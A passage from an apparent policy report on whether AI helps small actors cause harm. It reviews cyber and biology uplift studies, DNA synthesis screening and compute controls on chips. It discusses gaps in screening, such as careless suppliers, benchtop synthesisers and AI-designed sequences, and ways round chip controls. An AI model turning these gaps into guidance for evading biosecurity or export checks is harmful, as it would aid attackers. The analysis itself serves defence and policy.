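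These figures all count discoveries or repairs, neither of which protects an organisation that hasn't installed the fix. The UK Government, which had teams scan its public code with frontier models, cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will help find and fix real flaws. Defenders' progress would be easier to judge if more organisations also published how long their fixes took to reach users.

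### Small actors compared with states

The best-supported change for small actors is that attacks now cost less and need fewer people. One criminal extorted 17 organisations with AI help, and the NCSC finds that the newer tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. This should raise the number of attempts, one of the three factors in the earlier estimate of total risk.

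There is less evidence that AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed against a well-protected target. The NCSC says the tools AI agents use in these attacks offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But the criminal in Google's case did gain a rare ability, and AISI's tests suggest more will follow as open-weight models improve. For now, small actors seem to be most successful against organisations that have neglected basic security.

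None of the cases shows a small group using AI to do the kind of damage that once took a state, such as shutting down a power grid. A state probably carried out the most costly attack, which relied on long preparation that AI hasn't yet made unnecessary. Attackers' motives may also limit the harm. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, though it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

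States also benefit from AI, which they can combine with trained staff, intelligence about their targets and protection from arrest. The NCSC expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. It also thinks AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by that year. A criminal group could carry out such an attack and do serious public harm, even if it wanted only money.

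## What does the evidence from biology show?

There are far fewer real biological attacks to study than cyberattacks, so most of the evidence comes from experiments comparing people with and without AI. Beginners with AI do much better on problems they can solve at a computer, but in the largest published laboratory trial, AI did not make them significantly more likely to finish the work. However, that trial used models from mid-2025, and some participants failed because the models gave them wrong advice.

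### Why attackers may have the advantage

People cite biology more often than any other field as favouring attackers. A pathogen spreads without further effort by whoever releases it, while vaccines take time to reach a whole population.

Suppose each infected person infects two others and each round of infection takes five days. One case leads to about 1,000 new cases per round after 50 days and about 1 million after 100. The UK government aims to be able to develop vaccines and treatments within 100 days (*UK Biological Security Strategy*, 2026). Even a vaccine that met this goal would come very late, and people would still have to receive it. But if masks and isolation cut the number each person infects to 1.1 from the start, there would be only about seven new cases per round after 100 days. The attacker's advantage therefore depends heavily on how early defenders can slow the spread.

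Defenders also get regular practice, because natural outbreaks call for much the same hospitals, laboratories and vaccines. AI helps them too. The UK government reports that a University of Cambridge team has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, which is meant to protect against whole families of viruses, including mutated ones. If it works, defenders will need fewer separate vaccines for individual pathogens. It would still have to be tested in trials, manufactured and distributed.

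### Help for novices and help for experts

A chatbot can explain a method to a beginner or suggest why an experiment failed, so chatbots could increase the number of people able to attack. Developers train biological design tools on genetic sequences or protein structures, and scientists use them to propose new ones. A novice gains little from a design they can't build or test, so these tools mostly help people with training, and could increase the harm that a skilled attacker does.

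In 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. AI can therefore write a whole viral genome, but the scientists had to test the designs to find out which ones worked. Testing a virus on bacteria is quick and cheap. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a new virus would spread among people, which is the step Montague considers the hardest. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) mentions a more recent New York Times report of scientists using AI to create new kinds of viruses.

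Experts use chatbots too. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that worried the company (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked them. The cases don't prove that anyone meant harm, but they are a reason to test what chatbots do for experts as well as beginners.

### From planning exercises to expert tests

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other sources, such as the internet. Measuring it requires a comparison group. In April 2026 The New York Times reported that chatbots had told scientists how to make biological weapons. Such answers are alarming, but on their own they don't show how much a person could have learned without a chatbot.

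The RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest published an early comparison in January 2024. Small teams posing as attackers wrote plans, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and nobody tried to carry out a plan.

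In the same month, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet gave slightly more accurate answers than those who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, the average gain was 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither was statistically significant.

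By 2025 models were beating specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, by Götting and colleagues, asks about problems that arise in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. But specialists wrote the questions in technical language, so the test does not measure how much a model would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

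AI companies also ran their own trials. In one by Anthropic, people planning with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, a much larger effect than RAND or OpenAI had found a year earlier. But the trial was small and again tested only written plans. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices make weapons. Failing to rule this out is weaker evidence than finding that the models would help. Bengio and colleagues don't say which side gains more from AI in biology, and they find it hard to judge how far material obstacles still hold attackers back.

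The clearest evidence of large uplift comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others. It compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so many of the novices were not getting answers as accurate as the models could give.

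### The 2025 laboratory trial

Earlier hands-on trials were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one, run for the research organisation Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

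The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI but none in the laboratory methods. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

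The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

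After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. If AI helped by the estimated amount at each of five independent stages, it would make overall success nearly six times as likely. But the same analysis estimated that AI made completing all three central tasks only about 1.3 times as likely, so gains at separate stages may not multiply as they do in the risk chain.

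The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the trial does and does not rule out

When a trial finds no significant difference, the real effect may be zero or the trial may have been too small to detect it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but few in either group did, so the trial could easily miss a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from about 7% to 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the change only 36% of the time. It would have detected a tripling of the odds 73% of the time.

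The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. A rough calculation from its numbers puts the effect on the share of people who finished between a fall of ten percentage points and a rise of seven. In estimating the risk from lone attackers, GovAI assumed a rise of ten points among science and engineering graduates. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of the trial's participants were undergraduates and many did not study science. But the trial gives some reason to think models from mid-2025 did not help as much as GovAI assumed.

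It is much weaker evidence about newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviews participants' conversations and notebooks to find out why the AI group failed at assembling DNA, one of the central tasks. Participants could do part of that task entirely on a computer, by choosing which supplied materials to combine and which method to use.

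| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group who reached it |
|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 29 people who used the right materials and method, 41% finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because the right materials were among those they requested, but many had requested several sets and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of those 56 finished, which made it look as though hands-on work had stopped nearly 80% of them.

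According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes behind many of these failures and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three tasks a person had to complete to count as a success. Still, a repeat of the trial with current models could well show more uplift.

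The trial may be a fair guide to what small actors could download some months later, because its models ran without their usual filters, as open-weight models can. If open-weight models lag by four to ten months in biology, as they do in other fields, they reached the level of the trial's models between late 2025 and mid-2026. No published measurement of the lag covers laboratory advice, so these dates are only a guess.

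### Hands-on skill and materials

Many biologists think the main limits on an attacker are practical. People learn much laboratory work by doing it, and some of what experienced scientists know is hard to put into words. Danzig thought Aum Shinrikyo lacked this "tacit knowledge". An attacker also needs equipment, materials and somewhere to work without attracting attention.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) is a reply from scientists at SecureBio. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic skills, so it is unwise to rely on attackers' inexperience. Their claim is about the easiest attack, not the most destructive one, so it is compatible with Montague's view that small groups cannot create a new pathogen able to cause a global catastrophe.

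The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI taught themselves to do it within eight weeks. This suggests that some tacit knowledge is easier to acquire than experts assume. But more than 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete the three central tasks, and most people who chose the right materials and method for the DNA task still failed when they tried it in the laboratory.

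AI could supply some of the missing skill by explaining what has gone wrong in an experiment from a photograph of it. In the trial, 60% of the AI group uploaded images, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Newer models may interpret images better. Automated laboratories could matter more, because a machine would do some of the work that a novice does badly. The UK government believes advances like these are making the skills for high-risk research cheaper and easier to get.

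Getting materials is a separate obstacle, since a supplier can refuse to sell however good the buyer's AI model is. The trial did not test how much AI would help with this. Participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A lone attacker would have to arrange everything and keep it secret, so the trial's success rates are probably higher than a similar novice would achieve alone.

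### How screening of DNA orders works

Scientists often order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. Screening means checking both the order and the customer. The company compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, it checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the material. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, also recommends that everyone involved keep records of these transfers and that makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA inside a laboratory, build in similar checks.

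Screening doesn't depend on controlling AI, because it works the same way whether the buyer used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also concentrates effort on a fairly small number of suppliers instead of the millions of people who use AI.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces companies' voluntary screening of orders for nucleic acids to the years after 2002, when scientists first showed that they could build a virus chemically. In 2024 the US government said that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screen. The rule did not bind anyone else, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, shortly after the requirements were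 due to take effect.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, people with federal life-science funding must now buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, which have to use screening software that NIST, the US standards agency, has tested. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

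It still does not cover private buyers. A company that sells to both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, that would make screening compulsory for every supplier selling to American customers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make DNA signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening.

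The UK government published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in 2024, but following it is voluntary. According to The Star, ministers were considering a law in August 2026. The European Commission included screening in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. EU ministers agreed on a related directive in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but their agreement did not make screening compulsory. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that rules for access to the large American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt American screening standards without a treaty.

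### Where screening is weak

Even well-run screening would leave gaps. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screen, and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, a supplier picked at random has a 72% chance of catching it. A buyer who knew which suppliers were careless would be less likely to be caught, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep potential attackers from finding out. A buyer who can't tell which suppliers are careful risks being reported to the police with every order. Fear of discovery once led Aum Shinrikyo to dismantle its laboratories.

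Benchtop machines are a harder problem, because they let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The American policy covers new machines but not the many already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy those back but doesn't require it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage by the journal *Science*. The article also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who says scientists can alter organisms in many ways that don't involve building DNA from scratch.

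AI design tools may also weaken screening, which relies on recognising sequences that scientists already know to be dangerous. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a partial answer from Google DeepMind, which has shown that it can put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without stopping them from working. A supplier could then tell that a design came from a participating tool, but could learn nothing from the absence of a mark, because other tools need not add one. Testers can also check screening software against AI-designed sequences and improve it, and NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to do this.

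Enforcement costs money, and the American policy gives NIST a lot of work without guaranteeing funds for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that regulators already lack the information and staff to keep up as technical barriers fall. Screening should be little trouble for most legitimate customers, who need only show who they are and occasionally explain an order. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom 王 also quotes, hopes that the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers. That would make it harder for skilled people working alone to get DNA for an attack.

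## How would controls on computing power restrain small actors?

Controls on computing power, like DNA screening, focus on a few suppliers because nobody could watch every possible buyer. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them, so governments have some chance of noticing and stopping anyone who tries to train one. The controls work well against small actors who want to train a powerful model themselves. They do much less to restrain those who run a model someone else has trained, although a shortage of chips may still limit how many targets those actors can attack at once.

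### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for these controls in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other things an AI developer needs.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, in a data centre that needs a great deal of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone with a copy can pass it on, which is partly why the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict an encryption method called RSA. Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can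 count chips and look up how fast they run. Few companies can supply it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's most advanced AI chips, only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print them, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre chip designs.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties would give governments knowledge of who is developing and using advanced AI (visibility), influence over who gets compute (allocation), and ways to enforce rules (enforcement). With visibility, an unknown group couldn't assemble a large cluster of chips unnoticed. Governments could also, for example, direct more compute to defensive work and, among other enforcement measures, withhold chips from people who break the rules.

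An inspector can find a data centre without knowing which models are running inside it. The owner would have to monitor customers' work and report on it, which threatens the customers' privacy. Sastry and colleagues, who are leading advocates of compute controls, recommend exempting small-scale compute, which would include a small actor's own computer. They say that dangerous uses of small amounts of compute probably need other approaches.

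### Training past a legal threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the weights from theft. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later that year, California and New York passed laws with the same threshold.

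How long a developer needs to reach a threshold depends on how many chips it has:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 or H200 can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a realistic rate is 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take a single chip 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 800 years.

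| Chips working together | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 790 years |
| 8 | 99 years |
| 570 | 17 months |
| 3,200 | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days |

The person in Toner's example with eight chips in a basement would therefore need about a century. Chips five times as fast would cut that to 20 years. Reaching the American figure of 10^26 would take ten times as long in every row. This also makes large training runs fairly easy to police, because anyone who wants to finish within a few months needs thousands of chips.

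Thresholds therefore affect small actors mainly through the companies whose models they might use. If a developer has to protect its weights, a criminal is less likely to get a stolen copy, and if it has to test for dangerous abilities, it may add safeguards before release. The thresholds do little about someone who adapts a finished model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning a model with 40 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, which one chip could do in under two hours. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute.

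### Export controls in late 2026

Export controls are the most developed form of compute control, but American policy on them has changed direction twice in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its rules on sales to China. It began reviewing licence applications for chips such as the H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default (BIS, 2026).

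In November the bureau closed a gap in the rules that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that it applies worldwide. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.

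The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H200 chip counts for less than 21,000 units, so a data centre could provide more than 570 of them to Chinese companies without passing the limit. That is about 70 times as many chips as the person in the basement has. It is a small cluster by frontier standards, but it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 17 months.

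Congress may tighten export controls further. By 9 December the House had added three more measures to its final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but they were not yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Match Act would restrict sales of equipment for making advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track the chips they export.

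Most of these measures depend on where a customer is from and how much computing power they use, so a criminal in Europe with eight chips would not violate any of them.

Export controls could affect small actors more by slowing the companies that supply their models. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the November rule aims to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. Chinese developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek publish many of the best open-weight models. If a chip shortage slows these developers, everyone who downloads their models, including attackers, will wait longer for better ones. The measured lags don't yet show whether this is happening, since some have grown and others have shrunk.

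Any delay has drawbacks. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). People who use Chinese open-weight models for ordinary work, including defenders, would also wait longer for better ones.

### Checking who rents the chips

Most people who use AI chips rent them from a cloud company, so governments can require the company to identify its customers. Banks have similar duties, known as "know your customer". Parts of such a system already exist. The United States relaxed its controls on some chips in January, but the licence conditions published in the Federal Register require a Chinese buyer to screen customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. The November rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect owners in embargoed countries.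 Sastry and colleagues also discuss making cloud companies report customers who use large amounts of compute for training.

Identity checks are most useful against someone who tries to train a powerful model through a front company. Renting enough chips for 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. RAND's lone attacker, with a budget of $10,000, could afford less than a thousandth of that computing. The computer science student in Magic's safety policy, who has $1 million of computing, would have about 7% of what is needed. A customer who could afford more would be a large account, which a cloud company has strong reason to investigate.

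Renting eight chips for a day would cost only $384 at the same price, and the customer would look like thousands of students and small businesses. A basic identity check might still help by excluding known criminals, giving police a name after an attack, and deterring some attackers who fear leaving a record. But the company would have to monitor what customers were doing to tell a small attacker from a small business, and Sastry and colleagues want to spare small users that kind of monitoring.

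### Checking where the chips are

Export rules only work if officials can find out when a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The November draft of the Chip Security Act would let companies track chips through inspections, written statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

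In the signal method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster. Servers in several places can narrow down the location. The chip also has to prove its identity, or another machine could answer in its place.

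The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favours timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It finds that the signals would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but "non-trivial" price. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their significant shortcomings.

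Without waiting for a law to require it, Nvidia said on 30 November that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its tracking software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software locates chips using signal delays and other data, and already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

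Location checks could expose a smuggler who sends thousands of chips to China, or a terrorist group running a few smuggled ones in an embargoed country. They would not expose someone who bought eight chips legally and uses them at home, because those chips are where they should be.

### Rules built into the chip

Location checks are a simple example of hardware-enabled guarantees, chip features that enforce a rule or let the chip's owner prove they are following it. Sastry and colleagues discuss several stronger guarantees, which governments might one day use to verify compliance with a treaty.

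One option is to limit how quickly a chip can exchange data with chips outside a small group. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the limit would stop a buyer from building a training cluster out of many small purchases. Because each small group could still run a finished model, the limit would not affect ordinary users, but it would not prevent most misuse by small actors either.

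Another option is a chip that stops working unless its owner regularly renews a digital permit. Officials could refuse to renew the permit of a stolen or smuggled chip. Of these controls, this one could in principle do the most to restrain a person with eight chips in a basement. But manufacturers would have to build it into nearly every capable chip, including gaming chips, and the millions already in use would not have it. Whoever issued the permits could also switch off other people's computers, and a government might abuse that power or a hacker might steal it.

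A chip could also require several parties to approve a very large training run, which would restrain frontier developers but not amateurs. Sastry and colleagues say some compute policies are ready for trials and others need basic research, and they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

### Why running a model is harder to police

All of these controls work best against training because running a finished model takes so little computing power. Two H200 chips, with a combined 282 gigabytes of memory, can run GLM-5.3, which needs at least 217 gigabytes.

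Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Someone who had a 40-billion-weight model produce 10 million tokens a day, or roughly 75 books, would use about 3 × 10^20 operations in a year, which is about 1/34,000 of 10^25. At the rate used earlier, one chip could do this in just over eight days, though chips are usually less efficient when they run a model for one person. An inspector who can easily find 3,200 chips working together for 90 days is very unlikely to notice computing on this small a scale.

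Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators could not reliably find every use of a model, because each copy needs little compute to run and criminals may have stolen the weights. They conclude that regulators should also watch development, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention controls the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

This is a good argument for watching training runs, but doing so gives governments only one chance to act, after they learn of a dangerous model and before its weights get out. A model needs its largest input, the computing power for training, only once, whereas a maker of chemical weapons needs more ingredients for every batch.

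### The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues try to deal with this weakness by combining compute security with information security and safeguards on AI companies' services.

For compute security, governments would monitor shipments of advanced chips, keep inventories and use location features to track the chips. They would also verify that owners have taken obsolete chips out of service. This matters for small actors because a chip that is too slow or too scarce for frontier training can still run a trained model, and may be cheap second-hand.

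Fixing flaws in a company's computers is the more straightforward part of information security. The company also has to guard against insiders, including employees who might leak a model out of conviction, without making security so strict that nobody can work. American export law now offers less help with this, because the November rule removed the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The government had never enforced that classification.

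Hendrycks and colleagues compare the safeguards on AI companies' services to DNA screening. A company would refuse requests for help with an attack and verify customers' stated identities.

As long as developers keep their weights secret, the plan restricts a small actor's main options fairly well. A terrorist group couldn't get enough chips to train a model, would have trouble stealing one, and would face refusals and monitoring if it used a company's service. Once the weights are public, whether through theft or release, only compute security still applies.

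### How chips limit the scale of an attack

Compute security might still greatly limit an attacker who can copy a model's weights for free, because each chip can do only so much work at a time, so the attacker can't run unlimited copies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it, and the same should be true of criminals.

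Suppose that eight chips can run 100 AI agents (an invented number) at once and that each agent takes 15 hours to attack one target, about as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's well-defended network. A developer has just published a fix for a serious flaw, and the attacker wants to exploit the flaw before the victims install the fix.

| Time until victims install the fix | Targets attacked with 8 chips | Targets attacked with 800 chips |
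|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 4,400 | 440,000 |
| 3 days | 400 | 40,000 |
| 1 day | 100 | 10,000 |

An attacker with few chips can partly compensate by working longer, but only while the victims remain exposed. Faster repairs and limits on compute therefore reinforce each other. Eight chips are enough to attack thousands of victims if they take 28 days to make repairs, but the attacker needs hundreds of chips if they take one day.

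Price alone wouldn't prevent the larger attack, since renting 800 chips for a day would cost about $38,000. Identity checks are much more useful here than against someone who rents eight, because few new customers ask for 800 chips at short notice. An attacker could divide the order among many accounts or hijack other people's machines, but either would take more work and create more chances for mistakes. Sastry and colleagues also point out that once owners notice intruders on their chips, they can easily remove them. Large defenders face none of these obstacles, so limiting attackers' compute could leave their agents heavily outnumbered by the defenders'.

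This is the best argument that compute controls can restrain small actors who already have a good model. It applies mainly to attacks whose harm grows with the number of targets, such as ransomware and fraud, and to attacks that need a very large search. It also weakens over time. If the cost of a given result keeps falling 13-fold a year, entirely because it needs less computing, the work of 800 chips would take about 60 a year later and about five the year after.

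Some attacks hardly depend on scale. Sastry and colleagues mention designs for new pathogens, which people could share widely once a model had produced them, and computer viruses that spread by themselves. In both cases the model might need to succeed only once, and a handful of chips could be enough.

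## Where do controls on computing power fail?

Chip controls restrain people as long as creating a dangerous ability takes thousands of chips. Any given ability stops needing that many within a few years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. People can also get around the controls by improving a finished model, building small models for particular jobs, spreading training over many sites or using smuggled chips. The controls still slow people down, but they currently delay small actors by only months, mainly because some companies publish the weights of strong models.

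### The same ability needs less computing each year

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach a given ability with less training compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C₀ operations today will, after t years, take:

C₀ ÷ rᵗ

If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^23 in four years. The person with eight chips in a basement, who would need 99 years to train it today, would then need 1.2 years. A legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would no longer cover a model of that ability, because making one would take far less computing.

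The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after four years | Time on eight chips by then | Wait until eight chips could do it in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 4 weeks | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 4 days | 2.0 years |

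These figures assume that the chips stay the same. Faster chips would shorten every wait.

Threefold is on the cautious side of current estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, C, and assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute, F:

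C = k ln F + b

By this estimate, the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of about 6. The factor is e^(0.297/0.168), where 0.297 is the yearly rise among leading models in b, the quality of the algorithms and data, and 0.168 is the average of k, how much ability rises with compute. But k was estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the central estimate of this factor ranges from 4 to 20 depending on the family.

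Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The post acknowledges that the data are weak, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and most estimates leave out much of the improvement that happens after the main training run. The highest estimate here is 60-fold, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. After four years at that rate, eight chips could do in four minutes what now takes 10^25 FLOP, a result implausible enough to be a good reason not to extend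 the rate that far.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) does reach a threefold figure, but derives it from the falling price of running open models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. This supports a claim about training only indirectly.

The best reply to the decay argument is that small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. In one of its comparisons, as Epoch AI describes it, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds generally, the compute needed would fall more slowly for someone with eight chips. However, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates the trend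 to 10^23. It also leaves out better data, which may account for much of the progress. These findings give more reason to doubt the fastest rates in the table than to doubt the decay itself.

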